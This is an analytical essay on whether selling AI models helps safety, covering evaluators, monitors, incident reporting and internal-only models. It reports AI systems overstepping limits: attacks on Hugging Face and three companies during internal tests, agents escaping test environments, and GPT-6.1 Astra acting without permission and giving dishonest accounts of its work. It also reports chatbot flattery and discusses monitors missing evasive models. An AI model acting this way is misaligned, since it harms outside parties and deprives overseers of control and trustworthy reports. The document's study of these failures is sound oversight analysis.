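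The change puts premise 2 into practice, because OpenAI replaced a pre-release test with monitoring of real use. It also comes close to the second distortion, judging safety by numbers the company already collects to run its business. Enforcement staff look for customers who break the rules, such as the Russian operators who used ChatGPT to influence other people. They are much less likely to notice ChatGPT persuading its own user, because that breaks no rule.

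Nine days after the revision, OpenAI began to release a GPT-4o update trained partly on user ratings. The old persuasion test probably would not have caught the update's flattery, since it was designed to detect political influence. The timing was still unfortunate, because OpenAI had just decided to rely on monitoring.

### Rivals and deadlines

The third distortion is haste. In the same revision, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports the condition that overall risk must not increase. Anthropic had a similar clause at the time, which said that if a competitor had already created a danger, Anthropic's own contribution would be small and it might lower its safeguards.

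The reasoning behind such clauses is sound for one release. If anyone can already plan an attack with a rival's model, a second model with the same ability adds little danger, and withholding it mainly loses the company customers. But the reasoning works badly for a series of releases. If each release raises the existing risk by 5%, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases. OpenAI's condition would prevent this if the company applied it strictly, but OpenAI itself judges whether overall risk has increased. The existence of these clauses doesn't show that either company has used them.

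Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing models it judged "high risk" if it had taken enough steps to reduce the danger, whereas before it had ruled out anything above "medium". The change could be a concession to the market. It could also be a sensible correction, because a dangerous ability matters less if the safeguards work. Steven Adler, OpenAI's former head of product safety, was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the policy, but complained that the updated policy no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given extra training for a particular purpose.

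The best-known testimony about priorities comes from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work and resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. More usefully, he also said that his team, which was preparing for AI smarter than people, had been "struggling for compute" in recent months, according to Lawfare. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources. It dissolved the team almost immediately after Leike and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left.

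Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* reported that OpenAI defended its safety practices and that Altman said he appreciated Leike's commitment. Leike wasn't a neutral witness, since he had just lost a long disagreement with the company's leaders and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. But he was in a good position to know his own budget. His account also bears on premise 6, because revenue can pay for safety research only if the company spends it that way, and here a public promise of 20% apparently didn't guarantee that.

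### What companies promise to do after release

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies with standard practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each policy on 65 criteria, from 0% for no evidence to 100% for the highest standard. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%.

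Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for describing how they would look for new kinds of risk after release. Ten scored 10% or less for explaining how finding one would change their assessment of risk. Meta did best on both, though its process begins rather late, only when a model could carry out an entire threat scenario. By contrast, ten companies scored at least 50% for defining how they decide whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model.

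Most companies' policies explain in some detail how a model is released but hardly mention what happens when somebody discovers a new danger afterwards. This is a problem for the defence of commercial release, because the main argument for learning from customers is that they expose dangers nobody had thought of.

A low score only means that the company has made no written promise. Anthropic built Clio to look for unexpected misuse, and OpenAI now audits replayed conversations for new kinds of misalignment, whether or not their frameworks required it. Both companies have since published new safety policies. Stelling and colleagues also had to make many judgment calls, and they disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Still, a company can drop an unwritten practice without telling anyone, and it is most likely to do so when money is short or a rival is ahead.

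### What goes unpublished

The fourth distortion is selective reporting, which is nearly impossible to measure from outside. Strauss and colleagues counted fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind. They cite a report by the journalists Heikkilä and Morris that the company might be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. However, output also fell noticeably at three of the six universities, which have no product to protect, so part of the decline could come from the database or from a change in where people publish.

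In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the ground that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn (2025) that companies have used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models. Customers who use GPT-4.1 have no reason to care whether it meets such a definition.

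All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. This was one of the few criteria on which no company received any credit.

### Opening the logs to outsiders

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of information that would help outsiders check what companies learn from release: where businesses have installed a model, how people use the resulting products, and what harm follows. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some anonymised statistics about use, but companies disclose little overall. Reporting to public AI incident databases is voluntary, and the databases are hard to combine.

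Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access in tiers. Academics with verified identities would get limited samples of the data. Accredited auditors would see more, under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. For high-risk uses, the company would supply records of events and of how the system processed each request, along with details of the model version. A researcher could then link a harmful reply to the model and the training that produced it.

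The event records would use differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. This protects privacy well but hides rare events. At one fairly strict setting, the noise changes a count by about 10 on average. That is negligible for a count as large as OpenAI's 560,000 weekly users with possible psychosis or mania. But a new kind of failure that had affected 12 people might appear as 2 or 22, and a researcher would have no way to know the true number. Clio's minimum group size also hides rare events. Someone with deeper access would therefore have to look for the rare failures, and finding those is what supposedly justifies wide release.

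Companies also have good reason to refuse, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use the same logs that help a researcher study how a chatbot harms people. Strauss and colleagues want legal protection for companies that share data and for researchers who study it. They compare this with banking, where a bank has to report suspicious transactions to the government and customers can't sue it for reporting them in good faith. The comparison is slightly too favorable to AI companies, because a bank reports what its customers may have done wrong, while an AI company would often be reporting a fault in its own product. Full protection could help families like the Raines learn more about what happened but make it harder for them to do anything about it.

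### Reporting incidents in California and the EU

Governments have begun to require some reporting. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer commitments, which are harder to violate.

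The California law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The definition covers catastrophic harm, injuries or deaths that result from the theft of a model or loss of control over one, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. It does not obviously cover a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, or a model that flatters users excessively for a few days.

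The EU's definition is broader. Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including those that lead directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Some of the cases in the lawsuits against OpenAI might qualify if they happened in the EU. But the company must first link the harm to its model, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. A company making that defense in court will be reluctant to report such a link to a regulator.

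Both laws deal with events, but some harms don't produce a single incident with a date. The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT slightly worse for a very large number of people, and disempowerment appears as a pattern across millions of conversations. Regular statistics would be a better way to report this kind of harm. A reporting duty would have to specify what to measure, or companies would choose the measures that make them look good.

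### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. The promises followed an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or secretly working against their developers, and hoped to become one of the embedded evaluators.

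Earlier reviews gave companies more control over what the public could read. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the public version could include non-public facts only if the companies approved them.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

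| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without pay |
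| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees about its own role, saying in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

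Contact with staff is the most disputed restriction. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may discourage employees with complaints about management. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

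Apollo is also limited in how it can use what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these conditions as essential to the agreement. This right protects readers because they will at least know where the gaps are.

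*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify when evaluators find that a company's safety claim was wrong, since the delay then mainly protects the company's reputation.

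Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outsiders somewhat more access. Anthropic said in October 2026 that six METR staff have employee-like access and that it cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. According to NPR, a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own development has worried people in the field, so evaluators can evidently publish findings that are uncomfortable for a company.

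Ziosi and colleagues write that in many early audits of AI systems, the developer chose the auditor, paid for the work, defined its scope and could sometimes block bad results. Transluce has avoided one of these problems by refusing payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and workspace. But it still needs OpenAI's permission to return, and it hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027. A regulator could assign auditors in rotation and pay them from a common fund, two of the proposals that Ziosi and colleagues list, so that an evaluator would lose nothing by displeasing the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

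The most important limit for the argument about customers is what OpenAI's first assessments cover. They concentrate on models during training and internal use, and none of the four published scopes includes ChatGPT's production traffic. No outsider will check how many users in distress get bad replies, or whether OpenAI has left an awkward kind of harm off its list. The closest thing to such a check is Anthropic's work with outside researchers on Claude conversations, in which the researchers choose questions but do not see the chats.

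The choice of subject is defensible, since an AI that subverts its developers could do far more damage than a flattering chatbot. But even on this subject, the public will see only some of the findings. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and under its agreement it cannot publish anything it finds about that model. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

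## Models that companies use but do not sell

Companies use some of the most capable AI models internally without selling them. Their staff use these models for programming, mathematics and AI research, and encounter the failures themselves. If a company can learn enough about safety this way, premise 2 can hold without a product, and the safety argument for selling models depends mostly on the money it brings in (premise 6).

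### The model that OpenAI paused

In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of a general-purpose model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Only a limited group of staff could use it, and while working on their tasks it sometimes acted outside the limits they had set, at least once with effects outside the company. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behavior.

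OpenAI cut off access and made four changes. It built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions better, after finding that its models got worse at this over long sessions. It added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and can pause the work and alert the user. It also let users see more of what the model was doing.

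OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It gave some staff access again, and several weeks later it had seen no serious safeguard failures.

OpenAI gave no figures, so it is unclear how much "considerably more" is. Its replays were also imperfect, because the model may not take the same actions twice. Premises 1 to 3 still held in this case, which involved no customers.

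OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". This is a loose use of the term, because OpenAI repaired a model and gave the same kind of users access again, which is closer to a staged release. The episode is good evidence that companies learn things from use that they don't learn from tests, but it provides little evidence about premise 4.

Companies also face commercial pressure to use models internally, because a company whose staff work faster can build its next product sooner. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a well-loved system and slowed its work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the remark, also praised the pause but found it worrying that such a step counted as good news.

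### What staff and the public can each reveal

| | Staff use | Public use |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Thousands at most | Hundreds of millions for ChatGPT |
| Variety | Mostly programmers and researchers | Nearly everyone, including children and people in distress |
| Hostile users | Few, though an employee could misuse a model | Spammers, fraudsters and state-backed groups |
| Stopping | Quick, and the company can ask users what happened | Possible with a hosted model, but it disrupts customers' work |
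| Outside scrutiny | By invitation, or after an accident | Users, journalists, researchers and courts |

When few people use a model, a rare failure takes longer to find but happens fewer times while the company responds to it. Suppose that a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, and that 3,000 employees each give it ten tasks a day. They need ten days to reach the 300,000 tasks that give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A million members of the public using the model at the same rate would need about 43 minutes. If the company then takes three days to understand the problem and switch the model off, it can expect about one more dangerous action if only staff are using the model, and about 300 if the public is.

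Trying a model on staff first is therefore much better for finding faults that anyone's work can trigger, provided the company can wait ten days. It does not work for faults that depend on who the user is, such as harmful replies to a suicidal 15-year-old.

Staff may be able to find a model's most dangerous faults themselves. Engineers give models long tasks and access to company systems, and a misaligned model could do the most damage in that kind of work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists five methods: fixed tests, monitoring of training, monitoring of internal deployment, deployment simulation, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests a model's alignment. Only deployment simulation, which replays past conversations, clearly depends on outside users.

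Internal evidence can mislead if staff use a model under different conditions from customers. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing at which Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, said that companies often run models internally without safeguards, and that the tests they publish may not represent how they use the models. Staff who use a model with its filters off will see some faults that customers never would, and may miss weaknesses in the filters that customers depend on.

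### Danger before release

In January 2025, well before these incidents, the evaluator METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a company can endanger the public with a model it hasn't released. Testing before release suits cars and toys, METR wrote, because the main risk is to the buyer, but a powerful AI model can hurt people who never buy it. A thief could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model itself could pursue aims that nobody gave it, even during training, perhaps by sabotaging research.

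Stopping internal use would not remove the risk of theft, because a thief can copy a model that nobody is using. METR also objected that a company that develops a model in secret puts people at risk without their knowledge or consent. It wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to explain publicly how they decide whether to build stronger models, and to protect whistleblowers better. It still considered tests before public release necessary.

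Incidents in the summer of 2026 supported METR's argument about misaligned models. OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during internal testing at Anthropic. Gioino reports that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and that Claude was running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a day after publishing its account of the long-running model, so its new monitoring for staff use evidently didn't cover every place it ran powerful models.

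These incidents matter for premise 5. Trying a model on staff is normally one of the less harmful ways to learn, because no customer gets hurt, but this holds only if the company contains and monitors the model. The outside companies that Claude and OpenAI's systems attacked had not agreed to any experiment and got no product in return.

Outsiders also find it harder to check what a company learns internally. Fortune (2026) reported that Guidelight, which scored AI companies' preparations for controlling their models, could use only documents the companies had published. A weak score might therefore mean poor safeguards or just poor disclosure. In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a voluntary policy for reporting misalignment and released six reports on behaviour it had seen in the previous six months. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers how OpenAI investigates and discloses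 such cases. Employees can propose incidents for publication, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, but disagreements go to OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group.

Courts may learn more about internal models than voluntary reports reveal. EconoTimes reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments. The families' lawsuits over ChatGPT began with conversations that relatives found on a phone, but nobody outside the company has an equivalent record of an internal test. Outsiders other than OpenAI's embedded assessors therefore mostly depend on the company or a victim to report that something went wrong.

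### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the launch because the model did worse than its predecessor on two measures of alignment. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

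Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Beaumont called the decision a delay, but according to Zeff, OpenAI planned to focus on the safety of later, stronger models instead. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

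Customers played no part in finding these faults, since none of them had used the model. But many customers want an agent that finishes the job without stopping to ask, and the persistence that made GPT-6.1 Astra more useful was linked to what made it unsafe. Safety therefore conflicted with sales, as it had not with InstructGPT, and OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away.

OpenAI deserves credit for that, though caution also had some commercial value by then. The company had already paused training after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. A bad incident with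 a new model could have hurt OpenAI with both investors and governments.

By November, OpenAI had turned this caution into two safety reviews. A model and its safeguards must now pass one before staff can use the model outside the research environment and another before release to outside users. Before staff use, EconoTimes reports, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs more tests and examines the alerts from staff use, which makes internal use a formal source of evidence about whether a model is ready to sell. OpenAI acknowledged that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases.

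### The debate over keeping models inside

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described arguments about whether to keep new frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Employees also told her they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

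Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what most employees think, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But staff are almost the only people who can compare the unreleased models with the ones on sale, so their fears are better evidence than an outsider's guess.

If a company kept a model internal, fraudsters could not use it, and the company could shut it down without breaking thousands of businesses' products. But the model could still be stolen, and it could still misbehave with access to the company's systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. METR had argued essentially the same thing nearly two years earlier, and the hacking incidents had made it hard to deny.

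Withholding also creates a political problem, because a company that keeps its best model to itself benefits from using it while everyone else has to guess what it can do. METR warned that highly capable models might give their makers immense power, and thought the public had a right to know what was going on in time to respond.

Companies have options between staff use and general sale. In April 2026, Anthropic limited a preview of its Mythos model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared how the public might use the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Chosen companies can bring expertise and real work that a developer's own staff lack. But they are vetted and mostly well-meaning,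 so they have the same weakness as the research partners OpenAI picked for GPT-2.

### The case that lessons carry over

Premise 4 is hard to test because the strongest models it refers to don't exist yet. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the engineering case for it in a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's long-term alignment team. Patel said he could not think of another field in which people had made something safer mainly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find. He thought this was mostly because people had used these systems, noticed the failures and corrected them.

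This is a strong argument for learning from use, but the comparison with aviation partly assumes what premise 4 has to prove. If investigators find a cracked part in one aircraft, airlines can inspect the same part in every other aircraft of that type, and the next design will obey the same physics. Engineers usually can't point to the part of an AI model that made it ignore an instruction, so they can't leave it out of the next one. Aviation also has independent investigators, while AI companies mostly investigate themselves.

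Sutskever himself had founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with a plan to build superintelligence without selling weaker models first. Asked whether that was still the plan, he answered "Maybe". He saw merit in avoiding the market's "rat race" and the difficult trade-offs it forces on companies. But he said that "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan", including SSI's, and that the real question was what to release first.

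Over the previous year, he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He reasoned that companies have to show people powerful AI because it is very hard to imagine, even for most people who work on it. He predicted that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety, and governments and the public would want to act. The pauses of 2026 fit his prediction about companies well.

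But Sutskever mainly wanted people to see powerful AI so that they could respond to it. He was not arguing that customers help to fix the next model by exposing faults. A free public demonstration would serve his purpose almost as well as a product, and perhaps better if the product hid its most alarming abilities.

Sutskever also questioned premise 6. He said that a company with a product spends much of its computing power on serving customers, hires engineers and salespeople, and assigns researchers to product features, which leaves much less for research than the company's size suggests. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that what matters is how a company uses the money, and that larger companies divide theirs among more projects. Both points can be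 right, but if the estimates were roughly accurate, OpenAI still had far more than SSI to spend on research, although selling products did not ensure that it spent the money on safety.

### Small steps and large ones

Robert Trager thinks iterative deployment works best with frequent, minor changes, which gives premise 4 a condition people can check. He told Nolan that the approach may not be practical for OpenAI because some of its systems could differ greatly from its earlier releases. He was not convinced by the company's argument that the impact would change little from one system to the next.

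The evidence so far supports his view. Conversations with GPT-5.2 predicted the behaviour of GPT-5.4, a similar model, fairly well. The long-running model of 2026 was a bigger change. OpenAI had designed its tests around shorter tasks, and they missed the model's failures. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that lessons carry over better between similar chatbots than to a model doing a new kind of work.

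OpenAI came close to saying this in September 2026. It wanted safety documentation for frontier training runs, but warned that making it as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If each level brings new complexity, some of its failures will be new. That weakens Patel's comparison with aircraft. The warning is also less optimistic than OpenAI's 2025 view of a smooth series in which each system resembles the next.

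Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, raised an objection that would apply even if lessons carried over perfectly. He told Nolan that gradual release may expose the public to harmful behaviour before the company has fully dealt with it. A failure then has to harm someone before the company learns to prevent it. This may be acceptable for mild failures, but not for a model that could help attack a power grid. Starting with closely monitored staff use partly answers Chaudhry's objection, because fewer people are exposed and the company can stop sooner.

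### Finding a cause or patching a symptom

Lessons are also more likely to carry over if the company has found out why a failure happened. In his response to OpenAI's July account, Mowshowitz wrote that iterative development can work if a company uses each episode to find the underlying problem, but that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it instead repairs one visible failure after another.

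The difference shows up in a simple formula:

harmful actions that get through = attempts × (1 − share caught).

Suppose a model tries something forbidden 1,000 times a month and the monitor catches 95% of the attempts, so 50 get through. Improving the monitor until it catches 99% reduces this to 10. Now suppose the next model makes 5,000 attempts a month and, being more capable, is twice as likely to get past the improved monitor. It succeeds 100 times a month, twice as often as the first model did before the improvement. Training that greatly reduced the attempts would have addressed the problem more directly, and the company would depend less on its monitor improving as fast as its models.

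In July, OpenAI improved its monitoring and trained the model to remember instructions. Mowshowitz accepted that this had probably helped somewhat, but doubted that forgetting was the real cause of the failures. He thought the model's drive to finish the task was overriding its instructions and what the user plainly wanted. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't explained why its earlier monitoring system caught the failures only afterwards, or how the new one would catch unanticipated kinds of behaviour.

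He suggested that the right response might be to treat the training run as a failure and start again, because correcting visible misbehaviour could teach a model to hide it. He admitted that this currently looks like an unreasonably high standard. Restarting would certainly be expensive, and it helps only if the developers know what to do differently.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra gives his view some support. About two months after OpenAI described its repairs, this new model did worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised. The cause may have been different, and OpenAI has not said whether the tests that caught the problem came from the earlier incidents. If they did, those incidents helped OpenAI detect this kind of fault in a new model, even though the repairs did not prevent it. That would still be useful, because detecting the fault kept the model from the public.

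A company could show that it had fixed a cause of misbehavior by counting how often the model attempts bad actions, including attempts that safeguards block, on tasks that were not used to design the fix. If the number of attempts dropped on those tasks and stayed low in the next model, premise 4 would have much better support. OpenAI's July account mostly covers how well the safeguards caught bad actions in situations where the model had already misbehaved.

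### When the best models are not for sale

The gap between internal and public models varies. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell. In September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By November, Mills's sources described the internal models at both companies as far more powerful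 than the public ones.

A wider gap weakens premise 4. Suppose, for illustration, that the lessons from each model cover 90% of the serious faults in the next. A company that sells every model won't anticipate 10% of each new model's serious faults. If it sells only every fifth model, the lessons from one public model cover 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the serious faults in the next public one, which leaves 41%. Staff will discover some of these while they use the four models in between, but probably not the faults that only a hostile or vulnerable user would trigger, so the public will encounter more of those at once.

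Because of this gap, customers find faults in an older model while their payments help build a stronger one that only the company uses. Premise 6 can still hold, but the company learns little from customers about the stronger model, which is the one it should worry about most. If the company also uses the internal model to generate training data for other models, as it might with Model 2, an unnoticed fault could spread to the models it sells.

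Selling can still improve safety here because a model has to meet a standard before release. OpenAI could earn nothing from GPT-6.1 Astra until it or a successor met that standard, so the company had a strong commercial reason to work on honesty and respect for users' permission. A company has less reason to fix a faulty model if its engineers already find it useful and no customers are waiting for it.

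That incentive works only if the company doesn't lower the bar when a launch is late. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations, with oversight from a committee of the board. A release standard also doesn't apply to a model like Model 2, which its maker doesn't plan to release. The 2025 framework required safeguards before OpenAI could deploy a model in its "High" category, but it required them during development, whatever the release plans, only for models in the "Critical" category, which covered the most extreme abilities. The review that OpenAI now carries out before staff use a model covers more unreleased models, because a model has to pass it even if OpenAI never intends to sell it.
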